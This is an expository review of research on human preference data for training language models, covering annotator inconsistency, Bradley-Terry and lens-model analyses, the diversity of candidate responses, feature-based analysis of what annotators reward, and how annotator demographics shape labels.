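Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. If so, the choice of whom to exclude would matter a great deal to a model's safety training.

The detailed results support a smaller effect. The researchers split participants at the median of an inconsistency measure, repeatedly drew five people from a pool, and took a majority vote with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure is probably the sum of these, 28 prompts or 18.7%. The 13 points are the difference between the averages of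 the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Li and colleagues also chose borderline prompts, with 84% in the middle of the range of intended harm. Verdicts flip more easily on these than on ordinary prompts.

A more serious problem is the measure itself, which doesn't compare a person's answers to the same question. The researchers grouped prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided by how much they varied across random sets of prompts:

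inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate a prompt. But the prompts within a theme can range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose five prompts about children run from an innocent question to a request for help with abuse. A participant who rates all five at 90 has no variance and counts as perfectly consistent. A participant who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 gets a higher ratio for distinguishing between them, and has a much lower average rating.

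That could explain the paper's other main finding, that "inconsistent" participants were more permissive. The correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias in unstable judgments. The correlation may instead arise because people who judge case by case rate fewer prompts as harmful than people who treat a whole subject as dangerous. If so, filtering out "inconsistent" participants would remove some of the most careful annotators. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

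One proposed direct test is to show annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, preferably in a later session. Repeating 5% would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. The test would identify people who answer at random, but it couldn't distinguish those with no opinion from those who form a new one each time.

### When a changeable choice is still a preference

Someone who changes their answer may still have a preference. If a person picks response A over response B 75% of the time, we can say they weakly prefer A, and the Bradley-Terry model represents this as a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences.

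Weak preferences produce a surprising amount of apparent inconsistency. If the person's choices on two occasions are independent, the chance that they match is

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625,

so this person would contradict themselves more than a third of the time without having changed their mind about anything. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators repeated 58.6% of their "slightly better" choices. Leaving ties aside, that is the rate one would expect from people who lean towards one response about 71% of the time. With only 29 such comparisons the figure is very rough, but the choices needn't have been nearly empty.

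If instability comes from weak preferences, people should change their answers mostly on close calls. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants, and showed six of the pairs twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to these repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time. They did so less often when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, whereas people with no opinions would have changed their answers just as often on those easy pairs.

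A 75–25 split can also arise if half the annotators always choose A and the other half toss a coin. The reward model then learns the same gap of 1.1. Random choices like these make differences in score too small but don't reverse them. Choices that follow something irrelevant do more harm. If people with no view on the substance tend to pick the longer response, the reward model will learn to favour length, and collecting more data won't correct this.

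Some participants in a study by Keswani and colleagues based their choices on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers conclude that one has to ask people for their reasons.

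### What annotators think the task is

Annotators with firm preferences can also interpret a question differently from the researcher. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could pass every consistency test. The same person may also use one meaning in a survey and another when reading an answer to a question about bereavement, and so seem to contradict themselves.

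Annotators' choices can differ from stated values even when they have written criteria to follow. As *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out, before picking a response an annotator has to decide what the user wanted, which principles apply and which one wins when they conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two public preference datasets and found that annotators had a lot of freedom in these decisions and often used it arbitrarily. Concrete questions leave less room for interpretation. This may partly explain why PRISM participants' requests for shorter or longer answers matched their ratings, while their abstract priorities gave no indication of the length they preferred.

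Detailed instructions narrow that freedom. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) uses the term "extension" for annotators applying the designers' own judgments to new cases. An annotator who loves long answers but is told to reward brevity should make choices that don't match their own stated values. Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and decide the annotator's role in each. Instructions can't explain the gap between statements and choices in PRISM, whose participants received no guidelines, but they could easily produce one in commercial data.

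Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that changing the task can change people's choices even when values stay fixed. People compared short stretches of play from a simple driving game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching the goal. One stretch may collect more points while another shows better decisions, so it isn't obvious which to prefer. The researchers tried displaying the relevant totals, training people to judge by a particular standard, and rewording the question. Each method moved choices towards the intended standard in at least some conditions, although the game's points stayed the same. Rewording had the least reliable effect. In a follow-up, people trained on one game didn't apply the standard to a new one, perhaps because they were tired.

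### What annotators believe about the model

An annotator who thinks of the task as training may also consider how the model will act on what it learns. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, while one with the same values who expects it to swerve now and then will prefer the long one.

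Their model of such choices has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but the score of each route depends on how the annotator expects the car to drive afterwards:

P(route 1 over route 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(A(1) − A(2))))

A(1) and A(2) are the sums of how good each move on the two routes is, given that expectation, and α determines how reliably the annotator picks the better route. A developer who leaves out the expectation will mistake the annotator's belief about the car for a preference for caution.

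Dandekar and colleagues then simulated how an annotator's wrong beliefs about an agent affect training. The agent crossed a grid towards a goal, past a cliff, and made random moves at a rate the researchers controlled. When half its moves were random and the simulated annotator knew this, the trained agent's average return was −7.36. When the annotator assumed a flawless agent, the return fell to −8.45, because the agent learned to walk close to the cliff and often fell off. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. With 10% random moves, the average return was higher when the annotator assumed there were none (3.11) than when the annotator knew the true rate (1.47).

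They also ran an experiment with people. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Participants who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

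The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the control group. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 people recruited and used only answers given with extreme confidence, so it is weak evidence about hesitant annotators. Nobody in the study judged a chatbot. Still, an annotator who has caught a model inventing medical facts might prefer the response that says to see a doctor, even though they would rather have a direct answer from a source they trusted.

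### Why choices alone cannot settle the question

Even a perfectly steady annotator, with no instructions and no odd beliefs about the model, leaves a puzzle. The lens model makes it possible to write this down. Suppose that a person values attribute k, such as informativeness, with weight w_k. They can't observe the attribute directly, so they infer it from features of the text, and c_kj is how strongly feature j, such as length, suggests attribute k to them. They may also like feature j for its own sake, by an amount d_j. If x_j is the amount of feature j in a response, their score for it is

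score = Σ_k w_k (Σ_j c_kj x_j) + Σ_j d_j x_j.

Collecting the terms for each feature gives score = Σ_j b_j x_j, where

b_j = Σ_k w_k c_kj + d_j.

Choices can reveal only the choice weights, b_j. With the seven attributes and twelve text features that Chen and colleagues studied, this model has 7 values of w, 84 of c and 12 of d for each person, a total of 103 unknowns. Even unlimited choices would give only twelve numbers from which to calculate those 103.

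A person whose choice weight on length is 1 may care about informativeness (w = 2), treat length as a moderately good sign of it (c = 0.5) and have no interest in length itself (d = 0). Or they may not care about informativeness (w = 0) and just like long answers (d = 1). Any other combination where wc + d = 1 also fits, such as w = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.5. When one response is a unit longer than the other, all of these people choose the longer one 73% of the time, so no number of similar comparisons can distinguish them.

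Their choices differ when the longer response isn't more informative and the person can tell. An expert might notice that the extra paragraphs in response A only repeat the first one, or that the shorter response B contains more information. The table shows how often each person would then choose A, which is one unit longer in every row.

| What the person perceives | Values informativeness (w = 2, d = 0) | Likes length (w = 0, d = 1) |
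|---|---|---|
| A seems 0.5 units more informative, going by its length | 73% | 73% |
| A and B are equally informative | 50% | 73% |
| B is 0.5 units more informative | 27% | 73% |

A reward model that learned only a length weight of 1 from pairs like the one in the first row would predict 73% in every row. This prediction is right for the person who likes length but far off for the one who wants information.

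If the first person doesn't notice the padding, they will keep choosing A 73% of the time while getting less of what they value. They are sincere and correct when they say they want informative answers, but their choices still favor length. Collecting more of their choices under the same conditions would only give the reward model more evidence for scoring longer answers higher.

The link in PRISM between length and perceived factuality offers some support for the first reading. But liking a reply overall can lead people to rate its particular qualities more highly, so someone who enjoyed the long answer might also have called it factual. If someone sincerely says that informativeness matters, we can rule out w = 0, but we still can't tell how much of the length weight comes from d.

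Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two. Researchers would vary the attributes and the text features independently, have outside judges assess the attributes, and ask participants beforehand about their broad priorities and concrete preferences. In the simplest version, participants would compare four answers to the same question: short and uninformative, short and informative, long and uninformative, and long and informative. Someone would probably have to write some of these deliberately, because a language model may never produce the short, informative answer or the long, uninformative one on its own.

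## How the responses on offer limit the values that choices can show

An annotator can choose a short, informative answer, or one that reflects a particular value, only if it is among the responses offered. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some annotators would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, both groups will choose for some other reason, and their choices will not show that they disagree about religion.

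*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators actually express. A preference is measurable if it concerns a feature that varies between the responses being compared, and expressed if that feature predicts which response people choose. Measurability depends only on the responses, so developers can check it before paying anyone to annotate.

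The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the variation is essential. If a response's score is the sum of its features times their choice weights, the gap between responses A and B is

r(A) − r(B) = Σ_j b_j (x_Aj − x_Bj),

where x_Aj is the amount of feature j in A and b_j is its choice weight. When A and B always contain equal amounts of feature j, its term is zero and every value of b_j fits the data equally well. Rare differences help only a little. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the standard error of b_j is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of pairs in which only one response has it. Suppose that only 10 comparisons out of 100,000 set a religious reply against a secular one. The standard error would be 0.63, too large to detect even a weight of 0.5, which would make the religious reply win 62% of the time. The reward model will still give religious replies a score, but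 the annotators will have had almost no influence on it.

### How narrow the usual candidates are

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which uses grief as an example, measures how often language models leave such gaps. It uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

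The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four responses to each. Two responses leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores for each person. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales.

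In all five countries, people's scores centred on "balanced" but spread into every combination of the two dimensions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side and, according to Zhang and colleagues, match only 41% of people's scores.

The 41% is a rough figure. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they divided evenly. Random choices among the three scored responses would give averages with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some of the spread among people is chance. The main analysis also drops every choice of the default answer, the one most like what models normally write. But the 41% includes anyone at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions, even people more secular than every model, which favors the models.

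The evidence on what models write is firmer. When the researchers sampled four answers to each prompt from the same model, on average only 15% of prompts produced at least one traditional answer, and 30% produced at least one that reflected survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values. The lean away from traditional and survival values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards those values in Hindi, but most preference data is in English.

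Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could recover a value from choices between such answers. To simulate an annotator who cares about only one value, they had GPT-4o always pick the response closer to that value, for example the more traditional one. They took the prompts from PRISM and tried three sets of candidates: independent samples from Llama, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and replies that Llama had written to differ from one another. They trained language models on the resulting choices in several ways, including direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model.

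With either of the first two sets, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones on the chosen value only about half the time, no better than chance. With the third set, they won roughly 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so its errors could inflate the win rates. But it had both roles for all three sets, so those errors can't easily explain the difference between them.

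This suggests another reason why PRISM participants who wanted a model to share their values did not visibly favor one that did. The replies they were shown seldom made that possible, at least on these two dimensions.

### Writing candidates that differ

Zhang and colleagues produced the third set by having one model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value. The models were evidently able to write such responses, even though they usually didn't by default.

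The researchers used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators chose among four responses at each turn. For the first turn, Llama generated three responses intended to differ, plus its default answer. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how people disagree about them. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

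The technique is a large improvement, but the typical set of responses still lacks some values. At 60% coverage, two prompts in five have no traditional response. The instruction also leaves the choice of values to the model, so any value that the model does not produce without a specific request will still be missing.

Too little variation among responses can hurt training even when values are not the concern. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to generate preference data efficiently, compared different pools of models for writing candidate responses. Using only the 15 largest of 30 models gave substantially worse results than using all 30, while the five largest and five smallest together did about as well as the full pool. Large models presumably write answers so similar in quality that choices between them provide little training signal.

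### Finding the features that vary

To learn what a dataset can measure, Movva and colleagues start from the responses rather than from a list of values, which would miss anything not on it. They find the features in three steps.

The researchers first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences using 32 features for the whole dataset, about four of which are active in any one pair. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does. This step doesn't use the annotators' choices.

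The features are only numbers at this point, so the researchers have GPT-5 describe in words how the responses differ in five pairs where a feature is strong (for example, "uses emojis"). Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its judgments don't correlate reliably with the feature, the researchers discard it.

Finally, they estimate whether each feature predicts the choice:

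P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, z_j is the value of feature j, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer responses. The coefficient β_j is the choice weight of feature j at a given length, although the researchers warn that the feature may not have caused the choice.

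To check how much the features capture, they compared predictions from the features alone with those of a reward model trained on the same comparisons. They measured both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share is 93% on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. It is only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the features miss most of what a reward model learns there.

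People also seem to notice these features. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations mentioned at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. A language model judged the matches, and a mention counted whether the annotator liked or disliked the feature, so a match shows only that the annotator was paying attention to it.

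The features support Zhang and colleagues' account of PRISM. Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the replies in PRISM differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the topic. In Community Alignment, the replies differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or a tight budget, or whether they emphasised practical steps or a change of mindset.

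A value's absence from the list is weaker evidence, because an autoencoder with 32 features will favour the most common differences. A value that appears in one pair in a thousand is unlikely to get its own feature. When the researchers allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, they found 72 distinct, well-described ones instead of 24.

### What annotators rewarded in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is easy to misread. The change is how often response A wins when it has more of the feature, minus how often it wins when response B has more. Because they put the two responses in random order, a change of −34 points means that A wins about 33% of the time when it has more of the feature and about 67% of the time when B does. The table shows some of their results.

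| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
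| Community Alignment | Gives practical suggestions without ethical or political reframing | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 (training data for an open model) | Gives a short, minimal answer | −34 |

The researchers left out mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, so the results don't measure how much annotators reward correctness. In most datasets, annotators preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other features mattered in only one or two datasets. In PRISM, people disliked both firm opinions and refusals to take any position, which suggests that they wanted responses that engaged with the question and showed some balance.

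Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same twelve features in 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. Several features raised a response's win rate in some datasets and lowered it in others. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance that emphasised harms raised it on Reddit but lowered it in Community Alignment. LMArena visitors strongly favoured an informal tone, which was the feature PRISM participants disliked most.

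The same person might enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread and find it grating in an answer about abortion, so the sign flips don't show that the people in these datasets have opposite values. The flips do mean that a developer who combines the datasets gives the reward model contradictory evidence about the same feature.

Refusals are the most consequential case. On LMArena, the responses in which the refusal feature was strongest were mostly appropriate refusals of sexual or otherwise harmful requests, and visitors nearly always preferred the model that complied. This is unsurprising, since the visitors had written the requests themselves and a refusal didn't give them what they wanted.

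To test how these choices affect a reward model, Movva and colleagues trained one on the LMArena data. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test, the model gave the highest score to the right response only 8.9% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on the other parts of the test.

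The experiment shows that a small set of choices about one feature can strongly affect what a reward model favours. The same relabelling also changed the LMArena rankings of language models, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on a chess-style rating scale. But the researchers replaced a preference that the visitors had expressed quite clearly with a safety standard of their own, rather than discovering what the visitors had really wanted. That may well be the right thing to do, but it has to be justified on grounds other than fidelity to the annotators.

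### Why mentioning sustainability loses

The refusal result is fairly easy to interpret, but the sustainability result is harder. In Community Alignment, a response that emphasises sustainability wins only about a third of the time against one that doesn't, after adjusting for length. Because 75% of the annotators place themselves at the political centre or on the left, Movva and colleagues looked for an explanation other than a dislike of environmentalism.

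Someone who cares a lot about the climate could still reject a response that raises environmental concerns because it doesn't answer the question very well. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Another wanted to build a website as a beginner, and the losing response began with hosting companies that run on renewable energy. A third asked what was driving the growth of remote work and got an answer about carbon emissions from commuting.

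These responses exist because Zhang and colleagues had a model write several answers representing diverse values. A model given that task will bring in the environment even when it has nothing to do with the request. The technique that makes a value measurable can therefore also insert it where it is irrelevant, and annotators then reject the response for that irrelevance.

Other results fit this explanation. Responses in Community Alignment also lost more often when they offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25 points) or focused on luxury (−10), and responses that didn't emphasise technology won more often (+19). Annotators seem to have disliked being given a theme they hadn't asked for. In at least one exception, responses that promoted traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority won more often (+17).

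But irrelevance may not be the whole explanation. Movva and colleagues also estimated how much the weight on sustainability varies between annotators. The weight averages −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so if the weights follow a bell curve, about 10% of annotators favour responses that mention sustainability. The weight also differs between countries and between political groups, which would be surprising if annotators were reacting only to poor relevance. The 75% figure is weak evidence because it describes all the annotators, whereas the analysis covers only English conversations. We also can't infer how much someone cares about the environment from their being at the political centre.

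A direct test would compare the weight on sustainability between prompts where it matters and prompts where it doesn't. If annotators dislike the topic itself, responses that mention it should lose on both kinds of prompt, but if they dislike irrelevance, the penalty should disappear when someone asks how to cut their household's emissions.

The same ambiguity affects reward models. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle learn to penalise mentions of sustainability only where they are out of place. But if nearly all the examples come from prompts where they are out of place, a model that penalises the topic everywhere fits the examples just as well. Such a model might give a lower score to a response that compares the emissions of two heating systems, even when the user has asked about emissions. A language model trained on those scores would learn to leave the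 topic out, and a developer might assume the annotators wanted this. Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not measure whether it happens. They suggest expanding the dataset with responses that break the association.

### Other ways of reading values from preference data

Researchers have tried other methods of finding the values in these datasets, and they differ in how closely they look at the choices themselves.

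In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted conversations by the human value they involved. They derived seven categories, such as information seeking, well-being and peace, and justice and rights, from a review of philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand, then trained a classifier on those labels and used it to sort the rest of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Information seeking and wisdom or knowledge dominated, while justice and rights came last in all three datasets, at 1.76% of HH-RLHF and under 0.2% of the other two.

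The method describes what the conversations were about. Learning about annotators' values requires comparing the responses they chose with those they rejected, and in HH-RLHF the results for the two are almost identical. Wisdom or knowledge makes up 33.84% of the chosen conversations and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights makes up 1.76% of both. The classifier labels a whole conversation, including the user's part, so a user's question about how to buy a slave can lead to the label "justice and rights" whichever answer the annotator preferred. It also reads at most 128 tokens, or about 100 words, of each conversation. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the final response, so if the classifier keeps the opening words, as such programs usually do, it often misses the part that differs.

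Obi and colleagues' figures are still a useful warning. If justice rarely comes up, annotators have few chances to show what they think about it. But a topic can also come up often without the responses ever differing on it, and counting topics won't reveal that.

In contrast, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examined reward models. They distinguished target features, which developers want a reward model to learn, from spoiler features, which it may pick up by accident. For HH-RLHF the targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment. GPT-4 Turbo marked each feature as present or absent in every response, and the researchers fitted

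reward = prompt effect + Σ (imprint × feature) + error.

A feature's imprint is the number of points it adds to a reward model's score when the other features stay the same. Revel and colleagues compared two public reward models, an earlier one trained without HH-RLHF and a later one trained with it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

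The comparison is good evidence that the dataset taught the reward model to favour harmless answers. It doesn't show that eloquence, for example, mattered to the annotators, because the earlier model already rewarded it. The later model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with the human choice in those pairs too, which could mean the annotators were careless or the two models share a bias.

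In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses. The true share of pairs with no difference is probably lower, because yes-or-no labels can't show that one harmless answer is a little safer than another. Still, if most pairs in a dataset about two values barely differ on either, many of the choices must have depended on something else.

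*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* comes closest to inferring a value profile from choices. The researchers took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which response in a pair better fitted each one. An annotator's choice can show which principles they put first only when the principles favour different responses. Such conflicts occurred in 15–20% of pairs in the two datasets they studied, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In the other pairs, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either response.

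For the conflicts, they counted how often the annotator's choice agreed with each principle against each other one, and fitted a weight w to every principle so that

P(choice agrees with c over d) = σ(w_c − w_d).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with principles c and d in place of responses. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle won every time. The order makes sense for data that Anthropic collected to reduce harm, but someone who ranks helpfulness last when judging dangerous requests may rank it first when asking for a recipe.

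In the HH-RLHF pairs where every principle that wasn't neutral favoured the same response, annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time. The researchers call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because an annotator may have followed a value missing from the list or disagreed with GPT-4o about which response was crueller. GPT-4o almost never chose against the principles, but it had also judged which response each principle favoured. The calculation also considers two principles at a time without adjusting for the others or for response length, so a principle can rank high because it usually favours the same response as a more important one.

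The ranking also depends on which question annotators answer. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which response is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. The ranking inferred from the overall labels ordered 25.6% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking, and 32.1% differently from the safety ranking. Each ranking also treats everyone who labelled the dataset as a single annotator, so it may not match any individual annotator's priorities.

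## Who the annotators are and how much that explains

A ranking of principles inferred from a whole dataset depends on who labelled the data. If Anthropic had hired different people to compare the responses in HH-RLHF, helpfulness might not have ranked near the bottom. How much the ranking could change depends on how much annotators' backgrounds and beliefs shape their choices.

### How developers found their annotators

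When OpenAI first trained language models on human preferences, it bought the comparisons from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers gave Scale's workers written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. The paper also warns against relying on the same workforce to judge the finished model, because the model could score well by learning what those workers favour, even if their judgments miss what matters.

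*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI project on summarising text, compared workers' choices with researchers'. The two groups picked the same summary about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the researchers were an unreliable standard, since they agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They reached 95% only on comparisons they had discussed. Excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers brought no improvement.

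OpenAI made agreement with its researchers a criterion for hiring InstructGPT's annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company chose about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text, compared responses and answered delicate prompts, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 to 7. Candidates also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively, but looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and comparisons, and a score of 6 for the written answers.

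An agreement test screens out careful workers with different values as well as careless ones. Judging by the summarisation project, OpenAI's own researchers might not always have reached 75% agreement with one another. The question about cultural groups could have made the team more diverse, but its members would still have tended to judge as the researchers did.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, expecting good writers to be good judges. It didn't screen them for agreement, and later found that they matched its researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. Harder comparisons, less careful work or a wider range of values could each explain the lower figure.

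Some public datasets, such as *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), come from volunteers. Its organisers surveyed contributors through the project's Discord channel. The 270 who answered were mostly men, but their levels of education varied. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sought breadth more deliberately. They recruited samples in the UK and the US to match each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas elsewhere so that no region would dominate. Their participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

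These accounts date from 2019 to 2024, and current practice may differ. Anthropic still pays people to compare responses, but the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is not public.

### Differences between groups

Most research on annotators' backgrounds concerns labels such as "offensive" or "unsafe" rather than choices between two responses. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) hired 1,484 Americans to build a dataset called POPQUORN, using samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. In one of its four tasks, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. With other traits held constant, Black participants rated the same comment 0.29 points higher than White participants did, and people aged 60–64 rated it 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men and women differed by only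 0.02 points.

Pei and Jurgens report several of these differences as highly significant, which probably overstates the evidence. Their regression adjusts for the comment but not for the annotator, so it counts one person's 50 ratings as if 50 people had given them. Suppose that a fifth of the remaining variation comes from some people rating everything higher than others do. The true standard errors would then be larger by a factor of

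√(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 3.3.

The reported difference between Black and Asian participants is 4.1 standard errors from zero. With this correction it would be about 1.3, which could easily be chance.

Groups can also differ for reasons unrelated to values. In POPQUORN's reading-comprehension task, where the questions had correct answers, people with graduate degrees scored higher than those who had only finished high school. Some of the differences in offensiveness ratings may likewise come from how familiar people are with Reddit's writing style.

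Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had American raters each judge the safety of the same 350 deliberately provocative conversations with a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work and kept 104. Which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement on a standard measure of reliability, but White raters were the most likely to give their group's most popular answer.

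The contrast between the raters and in-house safety experts was larger. The raters' majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The majority called fewer conversations unsafe even though each rater had 16 questions on which to object and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. The choice between a crowd and experts could therefore change about a third of the labels, even if a developer balances the crowd by age and ethnicity.

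Differences between countries are easier to establish because the samples are larger. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, who each rated 40 comments in English. Regional averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania to 1.19 in Arab countries, on a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 4. Twenty-five of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly.

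Yet region explained only 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country another 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. Part of that individual share reflects how high or low each person tends to rate, rather than their values. Someone who rates everything as mildly offensive adds to the variance without disagreeing about which comments are worse. This kind of difference mostly disappears in preference data, because even the harshest annotator has to pick one of the two responses.

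### Why group averages say little about a person

Inferring individuals' views from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy, and it can mislead badly. Suppose ratings in two groups follow bell curves whose averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart. A survey of a few thousand people would detect the difference almost every time. But if we drew one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-rating group would give the higher rating only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

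In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing an annotator's demographic group helps predict their labels. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, to learn that person's labelling habits. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they added the same layers but assigned people to groups at random.

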